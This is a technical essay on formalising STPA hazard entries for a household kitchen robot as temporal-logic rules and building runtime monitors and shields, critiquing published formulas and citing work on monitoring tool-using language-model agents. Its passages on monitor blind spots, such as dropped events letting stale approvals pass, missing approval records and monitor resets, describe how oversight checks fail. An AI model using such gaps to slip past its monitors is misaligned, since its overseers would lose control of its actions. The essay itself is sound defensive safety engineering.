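The formula Abdulkhaleq and Wagner print for a "too late" entry does not follow their own rule. The requirement is that the robot must not brake too late when the gap ahead is too small, but the printed formula forbids braking in that situation. They did not notice this even though they ran their formulas through a model checker, a program that searches a model of the system for violations. It finished in 0.29 seconds and found none.

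A formula in their train example has a similar mistake. The requirement forbids the controller from closing an open door on a person in the doorway, but the formula gives the door state as "closed". A controller could therefore shut an open door on a passenger without violating the formula. The same formula appears in their generated model file, so the mistake is unlikely to be a typesetting error. A model checker cannot find mistakes like these because it checks the model against the formulas, not whether the formulas express what the analysts meant. Evaluating the formula on one trace with an open door would have revealed the error.

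The newer rule, (c → a) ∧ G(¬c → X(c → a)), requires the action only in the step when the context begins. The trace "–, ca, c" satisfies it and "–, c, ca" violates it, which fits the ordinary meaning of "too late" much better. But the rule requires an instant response. A fast controller could perhaps send a stop command in the same step that its detector reports a person, but a language model that takes two seconds to reply would violate the rule every time. If a means "the arm is still", no moving arm could satisfy it. The rule also doesn't distinguish a robot that stops one step late from one that never stops.

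#### Too early

Handing over a cup is a good test for this type. Here c is "the person has hold of the cup" and a is "the robot opens its gripper". The newer rule, G((¬c ∧ X c) → ¬a), forbids the command in the last step before the context begins. The trace "a, ca" violates it, as it should.

Opening the gripper two steps early gives the trace "a, –, c", which satisfies the rule. The worst case, in which the robot lets go while nobody is holding the cup and it falls, also satisfies the rule. The person never takes hold of the cup, so the trace is "a, –, –", and the rule never applies because the context never begins.

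Petzold and von Hanxleden also could not build the rule into a controller, because it restricts the present command according to what will be true in the next step. In their later paper, they call this unproblematic because their other rules already prevent early commands. That is plausible for a controller generated entirely from such rules, since it sends a command only when some entry calls for it. Their reasoning does not hold for a language model, which can send any command at any time.

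For the cup, a simple ban works better. If c′ means "the gripper holds a cup that nothing else supports", then G(c′ → ¬a) forbids opening the gripper too early, whether by one step or many. This formula is close to the a → c part of the older rule. Petzold and von Hanxleden object that a → c also forbids a command from continuing after its context has ended. Their objection is sound for braking or pouring but matters little for a single action such as letting go.

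#### Applied too long and stopped too soon

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner have no formulas for these two types. The newer rule for "applied too long" requires a command given within its context to end when the context ends. Suppose a robot is pouring tea, where c means "the cup is not yet full" and a means "the robot pours". The trace "ca, –" satisfies the rule and "ca, a" violates it. But "ca, –, a" also satisfies it, although the robot pauses and then pours more tea into a full cup. The ban G(full → ¬pour) is again simpler and stronger. The level that counts as full must be below the brim, because tea keeps flowing while the robot tilts the pot back.

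The rule for "stopped too soon" is the reverse: the command must not end while the context lasts. For UCA-3, the trace "ca, c" violates the rule because the stop command lapses while the person is still in the path. The trace "c, c" satisfies it because the robot never began to stop, so a second rule is needed to catch a missing stop command.

If that other rule is the one for "too late", the two rules together are equivalent to G(c → a), because the command must start in the first step of the context and cannot stop before the context ends. A team that writes both formulas for one command has therefore adopted the every-step reading, even if it chose the once-only reading for "not provided".

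#### Testing the newer rules on robots

Petzold and von Hanxleden prove that a controller generated from their rules cannot violate any of the formulas, except possibly those for "too early". The proof assumes that no two entries contradict each other. They also tried generated controllers on Lego robots. In one case, a robot followed another at a safe distance. In the other, two trains met on a single track, docked so that passengers could change over, and drove back the way they came. They report that the robots behaved safely in the scenarios tested. Engineers still had to add the code that reads the sensors and calculates values such as the safe distance. Petzold and von Hanxleden ran these small demonstrations themselves, using commands that were few and known in advance, unlike those of a household robot.

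### Adding deadlines

None of the rules so far contains a time in seconds. A step might last a hundredth of a second on one robot and half a second on another, so the same formula could be strict or lax depending on the processor. STL avoids this problem by expressing time limits in seconds.

Asare and colleagues already attached time windows to events. In one of their examples, a door gives access to a dangerous power source, and the power must be off within a fixed time after the door opens. In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021), Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues write such conditions in STL. An artificial pancreas measures a diabetic patient's blood sugar and adjusts an insulin pump. Eleven of their 12 rules are bans of the familiar form G(c → ¬a), where c is a context such as "blood sugar is above target and rising, and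 the insulin in the body is low and falling". They learned the threshold for "low" from simulated data.

These rules also avoid the argument over "not provided". In every control cycle, the pump controller chooses one of four commands: decrease the insulin rate, increase it, keep it unchanged or stop delivery. When blood sugar is high and rising and there is little insulin in the body, separate rules forbid every command except increasing the rate, so the controller has to increase it and nobody needs to write a formula for the missing command. The method requires a complete list of mutually exclusive commands. A motion controller for the kitchen arm could have such a list, but a language model that composes its own tasks does not.

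For a response that has to arrive by a deadline, Zhou and colleagues give the formula G((F[0,t] a) S c), where S is "since". They intend it to mean that the controller must give the corrective command within t seconds of entering the context. Under the usual definition, p S c is true if c was true at some moment up to now and p has held after that moment. This causes two problems:

- While the context holds, the formula is automatically true. A patient could spend all night in a dangerous state with no corrective command, and the monitor would report no violation.
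- Before the context has occurred for the first time, the formula is false. A patient who starts the night in good health violates it at once.

The problems did not affect their results, because their experiments used a fixed response instead of this formula. They do not specify t, except that it cannot be longer than the time between a fault and the resulting hazard.

A simpler formula, G(c → F[0,t] a), is closer to the intended meaning. UCA-3 would become G(in_path → F[0,0.2] still), where "still" means the arm is not moving. The 0.2-second limit is based on the assumption that the robot needs 0.3 seconds in total, with the first 0.1 spent on detection. The formula cannot include detection time because the monitor can only start counting when the detector reports a person.

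This version has a loophole. An arm that pauses for an instant every 0.2 seconds and otherwise keeps moving would satisfy it. One remedy is to require the arm to stay at rest:

G(in_path → F[0,0.2] G[0,1] still)

The formula requires the arm to stop within 0.2 seconds whenever the detector reports a person in its path, and to stay still for at least another second. If the person remains in the path, each new detection extends the stop, so the arm cannot restart until they have left. The formula therefore covers the "not provided", "too late" and "stopped too soon" cases.

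It also works when the detector misses the person for a frame or two. Under Petzold and von Hanxleden's "too late" rule, each reappearance would count as a new context that needed an instant response. Waiving the stop if the path clears before the deadline, with G(in_path → F[0,0.2] (still ∨ ¬in_path)), would be worse, because the arm would never have to stop if the detector flickered every tenth of a second. With the longer rest, however, every false detection interrupts the robot's work for more than a second. A monitor also has to wait for later readings before it can confirm that the arm has complied, which makes the formula awkward as a trigger for braking.

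Here are formulas for the three kitchen entries. The times are placeholders.

| Entry | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| UCA-1, new movements | G((hot ∧ near) → ¬start) | The robot never starts to move a hot drink when a person is too close. |
| UCA-1, movements under way | G((hot ∧ near) → F[0,0.5] G[0,1] still_drink) | If a person comes too close, the drink comes to rest within half a second and stays at rest for at least a second. |
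| UCA-2 | G(take_on → (handover R ¬leave)) | Once the robot has taken on a cooking task, it does not leave until a person confirms that they have taken over. |
| UCA-3 | G(in_path → F[0,0.2] G[0,1] still) | If a person is in the arm's path, the arm comes to rest within 0.2 seconds and stays at rest for at least a second. |

UCA-1 needs two formulas because refusing a new movement is immediate, but stopping a moving cup takes time. The half second allowed for stopping is longer than the limit for UCA-3 because a sudden stop could itself spill the tea.

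For UCA-2, the formula expresses the version that the robot can check against its own task record. It uses R instead of U because ¬leave U handover would require the handover to happen eventually, so a robot that waited by the hob for a parent who never returned would violate it. With R, the robot can wait indefinitely. The formula has no deadline because it only requires the robot to stay where it is.

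The predicate "near" can have a numerical value instead of a yes-or-no one. In the form that *Achieving Safe Control Online through Integration of Harmonic Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2025) uses, "far enough" becomes d − D ≥ 0, where d is the measured distance to the nearest person and D is the smallest safe distance. Its robustness is then the margin d − D.

Real-valued signals also help with entries that don't fit any of the six types. In *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) analysed a car's automatic emergency brakes. They listed one UCA, braking too weakly, under "not provided", although the controller does provide the command. A formula in which braking is only true or false would miss this hazard, whereas STL can require a minimum braking force. In the kitchen, the same would apply to a robot that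 grips a wet cup too gently.

### Formulas for the causes of an entry

If the kitchen robot's camera freezes on a picture of an empty worktop, "in_path" stays false, and the formula for UCA-3 holds even though the arm is moving without a current view of the worktop. An engineer can guard against this with a separate formula for the cause, such as G(frame_age ≤ 0.1), which requires the latest camera image to be no more than a tenth of a second old.

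Gautham and colleagues do this systematically. In one of their scenarios, the car's speed controller keeps the throttle open while the emergency brakes are on. They identify three possible causes and write a property for each:

- The speed controller ignores the braking signal. The property is that whenever the signal shows braking, the controller must release the throttle.
- Messages arrive late. The property is that the time between two successive messages must stay below a limit.
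- The braking controller brakes without updating its signal. The property is that whenever the car slows down sharply, the signal must show braking.

They then corrupted the braking signal in a simulation. After four seconds, the distance to the obstacle ahead had fallen to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4 metres. The monitor for the signal update detected the fault well before that. The other two monitors did not detect it, because the speed controller was reacting correctly to a false signal and the messages were arriving on time. In another simulation, they flooded the network with extra messages that delayed the distance readings. The network monitor detected this much earlier than a monitor that checked the braking.

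These are single simulated faults, chosen to match causes the analysts had already listed, so they provide little evidence about faults nobody thought of. They do show that a formula about a cause can give a warning in time to act, but covering causes requires more formulas, each with its own thresholds.

### Desired Control Actions

Formulas derived only from unsafe control actions cannot distinguish a robot that helps safely from one that never moves. In the train example, Thomas addresses this by marking which behaviour is required for safety and which is required only for the train to do its job. Safety requires the doors to open if the train has stopped and there is an emergency. Opening them at an ordinary platform is the second kind.

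Petzold and von Hanxleden extend STPA with Desired Control Actions (DCAs), which analysts write while they are already examining each context. A DCA states that the controller should or should not give a command in a certain context to achieve the system's goal. In their cruise control example, the vehicle should accelerate when it is slower than the desired speed and the gap ahead is large enough.

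DCAs use the same formulas as UCAs. For a command that is desirable in some context, the engineer uses the formula for a "not provided" UCA, which requires the controller to give the command, and for an undesirable command, the formula for a "provided" UCA, which bans it. The engineer again has to choose between the every-step and once-only readings, since a car may need to accelerate continuously but a family wants the requested cup of tea once.

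For the kitchen, a DCA might be that the robot delivers a drink when someone has asked for it and nobody is too close. With a deadline of two minutes, this becomes:

G((requested ∧ ¬near) → F[0,120] delivered)

Suppose a parent asks for tea while the kitchen is empty, and ten seconds later a toddler sits down at the robot's wheels and stays there. The robot then has to violate either this formula or the one for UCA-1. Petzold and von Hanxleden require people to resolve contradictions between entries before they generate a controller, but comparing the contexts does not reveal this one, because the DCA applies only when nobody is near and UCA-1 only when somebody is. The formulas conflict because the deadline has not yet passed when the toddler arrives.

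## Turning a formula into a monitor that can decide in time

A formula can express exactly what the analysts meant and still be useless on a running robot. Temporal logic describes whole traces, which may be infinite, but a monitor only has the readings up to now. For some formulas, no finite number of readings can settle whether the robot has broken the rule, and for others the answer comes too late to act on.

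### Satisfied, violated or undecided

In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart give a monitor three possible verdicts. The verdict is "violated" if no continuation of the trace could satisfy the formula, "satisfied" if every continuation would, and "undecided" (they write "inconclusive") otherwise. The beginning of a trace is a bad prefix if it already makes a violation certain, and a good prefix if it already makes satisfaction certain. For example, once the robot has started to move hot tea beside a child, the trace so far is a bad prefix for UCA-1, however carefully the robot behaves afterwards.

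A formula is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, which is a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the formula. A monitor can therefore always detect a violation after a finite time. A liveness property has no bad prefixes, because some continuation could still satisfy it whatever has happened so far. A safety property in this technical sense need not involve harm, and "the tea is never cold" is an example. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the classic result that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property.

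The table shows which definite verdicts a monitor could ever reach for some kitchen formulas:

| Formula | "Satisfied" possible? | "Violated" possible? |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬spill | No | Yes |
| F wiped | Yes | No |
| ¬open U held | Yes | Yes |
| G(spill → F wiped) | No | No |
| G(spill → F[0,60] wiped) | No | Yes |

A monitor can never return the verdict "violated" for an "eventually" formula that has no deadline. Adding "always" in front also rules out the verdict "satisfied", because there might be another spill. Amjad and colleagues use a formula of this form, which requires every request to be eventually acknowledged, as their example of a property for which no runtime monitor is useful.

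Such formulas are common. Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for 97 LTL formulas that engineers had written when designing real systems. For 43 of them (44 according to a later passage in the paper), the monitor had a single state and could only return "undecided".

The problem also affects the once-only rule that Petzold and von Hanxleden chose for "not provided" entries. While a person stands in the arm's path and the robot sends no stop command, the verdict stays undecided, because the command could still come. It changes to "violated" only when the person leaves the path, so a monitor for UCA-3 would raise its first alarm after the danger had passed.

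Adding a deadline fixes the formula, because a spill followed by a minute without wiping is then a bad prefix for G(spill → F[0,60] wiped). Schirmer, Torens and colleagues make the same change for aircraft in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, replacing "eventually a landing command" with a landing command within 30 time units. The logic in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026) allows only operators with an upper time limit, so every formula has a finite horizon, which is the longest the monitor may have to wait before it can reach a verdict. In the kitchen formulas, the outer "always" has no limit, because the rule should apply for as long as the robot works, but the part inside it has a finite horizon.

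Any finite deadline makes the formula monitorable, even one of a month, but a useful deadline must expire before the hazard is likely to cause a loss.

### Rewriting a condition that looks ahead

Even with a deadline, the formula for the spill refers to the future. Past-time rewriting, which specialists call pastification, moves the check to the end of the horizon, when the robot has all the readings it needs. The rewritten formula uses the operator O ("once"), where O[a,b] p means that p held at some moment between a and b seconds ago. Under the rules in *RTAMT*, the spill formula becomes:

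G(O[60,60] spill → O[0,60] wiped)

The rule "if there was a spill exactly 60 seconds ago, someone must have wiped the floor since" refers only to the past. *Reactive Synthesis from Extended Bounded Response LTL Specifications* (2020) explains that a deterministic monitor can check such formulas because the past has already happened, leaving no alternative futures to track.

The disadvantage is a fixed delay as long as the horizon. In an example from the RTAMT documentation, a formula combines "eventually within 2" with "always for 3", and the library evaluates it 5 time units late. The formula for UCA-3, G(in_path → F[0,0.2] G[0,1] still), has the same structure and a delay of 1.2 seconds. But if the arm is moving 0.2 seconds after the detector reports a person, the violation is already certain, because the required rest can no longer begin in time. A monitor that waits for the end of the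 horizon reports this violation a full second later than it could.

For UCA-3, there is a better solution, which is to write the rule about the past from the start:

G(O[0.2,1.2] in_path → still)

The arm must be still now if anyone was in its path between 0.2 and 1.2 seconds ago. This rule is slightly stricter than the original, because an arm that stops early has to wait a little longer before it restarts, but it lets the monitor give a verdict on every reading immediately.

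The monitor doesn't need to store old readings for this either. In the technique from *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic using Sequential Networks* (2019), whenever the detector reports a person, the monitor marks the period from 0.2 to 1.2 seconds ahead. It then only has to check whether the arm is moving during a marked period.

Rewriting cannot make every rule preventive. A monitor can check Petzold and von Hanxleden's "too early" rule only by looking back once the context has begun, and by then a robot commanded to open its gripper has already let go of the cup.

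### An automaton for the unattended hob

Suppose the family fits a sensor that reads whether the hob is on and a switch that can turn it off. The robot can now cover the case of a parent who lights the hob and then goes to answer the door. The rule is that if the hob has been on and unattended for 60 seconds, it must be off within the next 10:

G(H[0,60] (on ∧ unattended) → F[0,10] ¬on)

Here H[0,60] p means that p has held at every moment of the last 60 seconds. For now, "unattended" is a true-or-false input, defined later in "Defining 'unattended' and other words about people".

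An automaton for this rule needs one timer and four states. It starts in Idle and receives a reading every second.

- **Idle:** The hob is off, or someone is attending to it.
- **Counting:** The hob is on and unattended, but 60 seconds have not yet passed.
- **Due:** The 60 seconds have passed, and the hob must go off within 10 more.
- **Violated:** The hob stayed on past the deadline.

| Current state | Reading | Next state | Timer |
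|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Off, or attended | Idle | Stays at 0 |
| Idle | On and unattended | Counting | Starts from 0 |
| Counting | Off, or attended | Idle | Resets to 0 |
| Counting | On and unattended, timer below 60 | Counting | Runs |
| Counting | On and unattended, timer at 60 | Due | Restarts from 0 |
| Due | Off | Idle | Resets to 0 |
| Due | On, timer below 10 | Due | Runs |
| Due | On, timer at 10 | Violated | Stops |
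| Violated | Any | Violated | Not used |

The verdict is undecided in Idle, Counting and Due. The monitor has no "satisfied" state, because a family that was careful tonight could still leave the hob on tomorrow.

In the first trace, a parent lights the hob, leaves the kitchen at 20 seconds and comes back at 75. The automaton enters Counting at 20 seconds and returns to Idle at 75, with the timer at 55. The parent leaves again at 100 seconds, and the automaton enters Counting again, then moves to Due at 160. The hob turns off at 166 seconds, and the automaton returns to Idle without a violation.

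In the second trace, the parent leaves at 20 seconds and does not return. The switch takes up to three seconds to turn the hob off.

| Time | State | Timer | Verdict | Can a shield still prevent the violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | Counting | 0 | Undecided | Yes |
| 80 s | Due | 0 | Undecided | Yes |
| **87 s** | **Due** | **7** | **Undecided** | **Yes, but this is the last moment** |
| 88 s | Due | 8 | Undecided | No |
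| 90 s | Violated | 10 | Violated | No |

A shield that waited for the verdict "violated" would act three seconds too late. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, explain that in physical systems generally, by the time a monitor recognises a coming violation, it may be too late to avoid it. To leave time for a second attempt if the switch fails to respond, the shield has to send its first command by 84 seconds.

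For a rule this simple, an engineer can find the last moment by subtraction. Alechina and Logan, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, explain how a program can find it for larger systems. The program starts with every state where no violation has occurred. It then removes each state where every available action could lead outside the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. For the hob, it would remove Due with the timer at 9 and then at 8, if no command is already on its way to the switch. Alechina and Logan call the remaining states the winning region, and a shield must act before the system leaves it.

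Abate and colleagues avoid calculating the whole region by simulating the main controller's planned actions at each step. If the plan leads back to conditions that a simpler backup controller can handle, the system carries out the first action and stores the rest. If it does not, the system follows the last stored plan and then switches to the backup. This requires a good model of the actions' effects and a main controller that can specify its next actions precisely. A motion planner might meet both requirements, but they would be harder to meet with a language model directing household errands.

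Building the automaton also reveals a gap in the sentence. If the parent returns at 85 seconds and starts stirring, the rule still requires the hob to be off by 90 seconds. Most families would want the parent's return to cancel the deadline, and this requires adding a transition from Due to Idle. The engineer should ask the analysts before adding it.

The automaton also never leaves Violated, so if the hob goes off late, at 95 seconds, the monitor will not protect anyone the next evening. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, discusses a similar problem in software agents, where a monitor that stays in a violated state can block every later request, including safe ones. The simplest remedy for the hob is to log the violation and return to Idle once the hob is off. Ferrando warns that resetting a monitor can erase history that later checks need. For example, resetting the monitor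 for UCA-2 would erase the record that the robot has taken on a cooking task, and the robot could then leave the pan.

### What the monitor must receive

The automaton's accuracy depends on its readings. With one reading per second, it cannot detect a hob that switches off for half a second between readings. That hardly matters for a hob, but the rule for UCA-3 has a limit of 0.2 seconds and needs many readings a second. A single wrong reading can also reset the timer. If the camera mistakes a coat on a chair for a parent when the timer is at 59 seconds, the hob can stay on for another minute.

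Some monitors count steps instead of seconds, so their results depend on which events they receive. In one of Ferrando's experiments, a software agent that deals with computer faults may attempt a repair only if it received approval within the last six steps. If an engineer stops sending diagnostic events to the monitor to save time, the monitor counts fewer steps between the approval and the repair, and can accept an approval it would otherwise have rejected as too old.

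Events can also arrive in the wrong order. Suppose the parent returns after 59 seconds, but the camera's message takes two seconds to reach the monitor. The automaton will already have entered Due when the message arrives. With timestamps, the monitor could put the events in the right order, but it would have to wait for late messages, which uses up part of the safety margin.

The monitor must distinguish between an attempt and its effect. A command to turn the hob off does not mean the hob is off, so the automaton should return to Idle only when the sensor confirms it. For rules that restrict commands, the monitor must receive each command before it takes effect. Ferrando's proof that a monitor can prevent harm assumes that every action passes through a checkpoint that holds it until the verdict arrives. The design must also specify what happens if the verdict is late or missing.

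Ferrando gives a general test for a monitor's input. If two histories give a monitor the same input but require different answers, no monitor can be right about both. In a small experiment, an agent needed approval for each incident before it could send a report about it. With full information, the monitors blocked all six unsafe reports and allowed both safe ones. When Ferrando removed the information about which incident an approval belonged to, the monitors allowed one unsafe report. When they received no approvals, they blocked both safe reports. The kitchen robot would have the same difficulty with two pans. If a parent says "I've got it", the input to the UCA-2 monitor must show whether that means the soup or the frying pan.

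Finally, each input needs the value "unknown", as in the context tables. An input is unknown when the robot cannot tell what is happening now, whereas a verdict is "undecided" when it depends on what happens next. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts for unknown inputs, such as one meaning that the result is unknown but the monitor will never be able to detect a violation. These help with diagnosis, but the shield still has to choose an action. If it treats "unknown" as the hazardous value, as in the table for UCA-1, a minute of steam on the camera may make it turn off the hob while a parent is standing beside it.

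### Traces without approvals or times

Recorded traces often lack the events that temporal rules need. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran an existing monitor on recorded traces of language models using software tools, taken from three public collections. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a certain kind of risky action, such as deleting something, making a payment or changing a device's settings.

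Kekatos and colleagues found explicit approvals in the traces of only 6 of 483 runs in one collection, 2 of 571 in another and none of 6,899 in the largest. None of the collections recorded real timestamps or structured changes of state. Without approvals, "a risky action with no earlier approval" means the same as "a risky action", so the temporal rules amounted to a list of action types. The monitor flagged about 70% of the harmful runs in two of the collections, but in the largest it also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a simple keyword list would have produced the same verdicts.

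The rules worked better where the traces contained relevant history. For banking tasks, a rule that flagged a payment only if the recipient did not appear in earlier account data reduced false alarms from 44% of harmless runs to 24%, but it also reduced the share of harmful runs detected from 79% to 70%. This comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but a larger comparison that pooled runs from many models also showed fewer false alarms.

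Kekatos and colleagues propose that developers record twelve fields for every event, including the time, a reference to any approval, and the state before and after. They add that extra fields are not enough. In the largest collection, the user gives only one instruction, at the start, and so has no opportunity to approve anything. In a fourth collection, where the policy requires the agent to ask before changing data, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contained the user's permission before the change.

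The same thing could happen in the kitchen. If the robot never asks whether a parent has taken over, or its log does not record the answer, "handover" in the formula for UCA-2 is always false and the rule becomes "never leave the kitchen after starting to cook". The engineers therefore have to design how the robot asks about a handover and records the answer, as well as the formula.

### Choosing a formalism

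The choice of formalism depends on what the rule has to express and how much memory and delay the robot can afford.

| Formalism | What it can express | Kitchen use | Runtime cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | The order of events, counted in steps | UCA-2, with one cooking task at a time | One change of state per reading; usually little memory |
| STL | Time limits and measured quantities, with a margin | UCA-1 and UCA-3 | Memory for readings within the time limits; delay if the formula looks ahead |
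| First-order temporal logic | Rules about every object or person, without a fixed list | A separate handover for each pan | Memory and computing time grow with the number of objects |
| Automaton with timers | Any rule with a fixed number of stages | The unattended hob | Very low, but people must check it against the sentence |

Durations are awkward to express in LTL. Alechina and Logan describe a water tank whose valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. They write this as a chain of "next" operators, one per second. The hob rule would need a chain of about 60, or 600 with ten readings per second. In theory, the size of the automaton for an LTL formula can grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length. This rarely seems to happen in practice. For the 54 formulas that Bauer and colleagues could monitor, the number of states was about the same as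 the formula's length.

*Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) reports that, for several common types of STL formula, the memory needed is proportional to the number of readings in the longest time interval. At ten readings per second, checking the last minute directly would mean storing about 600 readings, which the automaton replaces with one timer.

First-order rules are the hardest to monitor within fixed limits on memory and running time. Schirmer and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that must reach each new waypoint within a certain time. Each waypoint needs its own timer, and the number of waypoints isn't known in advance, so the monitor's memory and running time have no upper limit. A kitchen robot can avoid this by accepting only a few cooking tasks at once and running one copy of the monitor for each.

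Engineers can also write a monitor directly in ordinary code, but mistakes are easy to make. Schirmer and colleagues compare a six-line specification with about 40 lines of handwritten pseudocode for the same rule: after a command to climb, an aircraft's altitude must rise over three readings within a second. The pseudocode contains an error they do not mention. Every new reading overwrites the result of the previous check, so the monitor reports a violation if the aircraft climbs as commanded and levels off before the second is over.

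A robot can use more than one formalism. Ferrando combined a temporal monitor with ordinary code that inspected the content and destination of reports. In a constructed test with six unsafe requests and 28 safe ones, each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through. Together, they blocked all six without blocking any safe requests. On a laptop, checking a tool call took about 0.6 milliseconds with one monitor and 1.2 with eight, not counting the monitors' own calculations. For the kitchen robot, delays in the camera, detector and brakes are likely to matter much more.

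## Choosing what the shield does and resolving conflicts between constraints

Of the three kitchen entries, only UCA-3 implies what the robot should do, which is stop its arm. Masson observes that the main intervention available to most monitors is shutting the robot down, which can make an injury worse. If the robot is crushing someone against an object, shutting down leaves the person trapped. The thesis cites Malm and colleagues (2010), who found that most accidents between people and robots involved this kind of crushing.

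A load can also make stopping dangerous. Tsai and colleagues compare a robot delivering an empty container with the same robot delivering one full of water. If someone walks in front of the robot, its normal stop is harmless with the empty container, but with the full one it splashes water towards that person. Engineers therefore have to choose each intervention as carefully as the condition that triggers it, and several groups have built tools to help.

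### Searching for a response with SMOF

The Safety MOnitoring Framework from LAAS, which *SMOF* presents, searches for suitable interventions automatically. The engineers work on one hazard at a time:

1. They write the hazard as an invariant over variables that the monitor can read, such as "the speed stays below the limit".
2. They divide each variable's values into a few ranges, with a safety margin just before the limit. Each combination of ranges is a state. A state that breaks the invariant is catastrophic, and the model treats it as irreversible. A state one step away from a catastrophic one is a warning state. All others are safe.
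3. They describe each intervention by its effect, meaning the changes of state it prevents, and by its preconditions. A static precondition must hold in the current state, and a sequential precondition must hold in the state just before the intervention begins.
4. A program assigns interventions to the warning states and uses a model checker, NuSMV, to test the result for safety and permissiveness.
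5. Once every hazard has a set of rules, the engineers merge the models and look for conflicts.

The tests in step 4 use computation tree logic (CTL), which describes a system's possible futures. AG means "always, in every future" and EF means "eventually, in at least one future". Safety is AG ¬cata, where "cata" is true in the catastrophic states. Permissiveness is AG(EF s) for every non-catastrophic state s, which means the robot can reach s from wherever it is. Without the permissiveness requirement, a monitor that kept the brakes on forever would pass.

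#### A speed limit

Suppose a robot must stay below 1 metre per second and the margin begins at 0.8. The model has a safe state (below 0.8), a warning state (from 0.8 up to 1) and a catastrophic state (1 or above). The speed cannot go from the safe state to the catastrophic state without passing through the warning state. The only intervention is braking, which keeps the speed from rising into the next range.

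The shield can rely on braking only if the robot was in the safe state one step earlier, because the engineers made the margin just wide enough to brake from 0.8. If the robot has been in the margin for a while, its real speed could be 0.99, and its inertia could carry it past the limit before the brakes take hold. In the model, 0.81 and 0.99 are the same state because both fall in the same range.

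SMOF finds one solution, which is to brake as soon as the speed enters the margin. The proof assumes that the monitor detects this crossing, so it no longer applies if the monitor restarts while the robot is already travelling at 0.95.

#### A prohibited zone

The airfield robot from Masson's thesis must not enter certain zones. The model records whether the robot is far from a zone, close to it or inside it, and whether it is moving. The only intervention is a full stop, which works if the robot was far away one step earlier. Stopping whenever the robot gets close seems an obvious solution, and it is safe, but SMOF reports that no solution exists:

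1. The robot is far from the zone and moving.
2. It crosses the threshold, and the monitor stops it.
3. The robot is now close to the zone, and its distance cannot change while it stands still.
4. The monitor has to maintain the stop, because a robot that started again could drive into the zone.
5. The robot can therefore never be far from the zone again, which violates permissiveness.

SMOF also offers a weaker requirement, simple permissiveness (EF s), under which each state must be reachable from the robot's starting state but not necessarily from every other state. With this setting SMOF finds the expected solution, but someone has to move the robot away from the zone before it can continue. An airport has an operator who can do this, but a kitchen robot that froze in a doorway could block a parent's way to a child.

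Masson objects that simple permissiveness hides how much the robot has lost. Rules pass the test whether they prevent the robot from returning to just one state or to any state it has left. An intervention that allowed movement only away from the zone would avoid the problem, but the airfield robot had no such intervention.

#### Adding an intervention

For the KUKA factory robot, adding an intervention did solve a similar problem. The robot must not have its arm extended while its platform moves above a certain speed. When the monitor could only brake, it had to do so every time the speed reached the margin, even with the arm folded, in case the arm extended a moment later, so the robot could never drive fast. The team added an intervention that locks the arm when it is folded. The monitor now lets the platform accelerate with the arm locked, and brakes only if the arm is extended. Masson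 notes that the team could also have accepted the lower speed, since the robot may not need to drive fast to carry boxes.

SMOF has trouble with larger problems. The airfield robot's collision rule has to account for several obstacles at once, which produced 94 warning states. The thorough search did not finish in a realistic time, and a faster search ran for four minutes without finding a solution. The team instead wrote rules by hand that stop the robot for tall obstacles and prevent it from turning towards lamps beside it. They then used the NuSMV model checker to verify that these rules were safe and permissive.

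### Shield synthesis as a game

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) treats the choice of action as a game between the system and its environment. In each turn, the environment makes a move allowed by a model, and the system then chooses an action. The system loses if it ever violates the specification. A program computes the winning region, which is the set of states from which the system can avoid losing whatever the environment does. The shield replaces any action that could lead out of this region.

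Their example is the water tank mentioned earlier, whose valve has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and up to 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. If the valve opens, up to 6 litres can enter before it may close again, so the shield prevents it from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. If the valve closes, up to 3 litres can drain away before it may reopen, so when the level is low the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres. These margins follow from the specification and the model, so nobody had to work them out.

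The shield's guarantees also depend on the model. If a burst pipe let in 3 litres per second, the tank could overflow even with the shield working as designed. Alshiekh and colleagues require the model to allow everything that the real environment can do. If the environment does something outside the model, the system wins the game by definition, so the shield guarantees nothing from then on. They tested shields in simulations with simple surroundings. In one, a car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of the experiment.

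A very cautious model can leave the robot with no safe way to move. If the model allows a person to appear in the arm's path at any moment, the robot loses as soon as the arm moves, because no arm stops instantly. The winning region then contains only states in which the arm is at rest. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that designers cannot compute a shield when no safe action exists, and that the practical remedy is to lower the requirements. For the kitchen, engineers would probably assume that the camera detects everyone at some minimum distance and that nobody moves faster than a certain speed. A toddler who steps out from behind an open cupboard door breaks the first assumption.

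Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment allowed by the model could then force a violation. Their proof does not cover the quality of the replacement, which can be any action that satisfies the specification. If the specification omits spills, for example, the shield might replace a slow movement with a violent stop that causes one. The decision-maker can improve the replacement by submitting a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the highest-ranked one that satisfies the specification. A language model could easily supply such a list.

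### From a risk assessment to a controller with YAP

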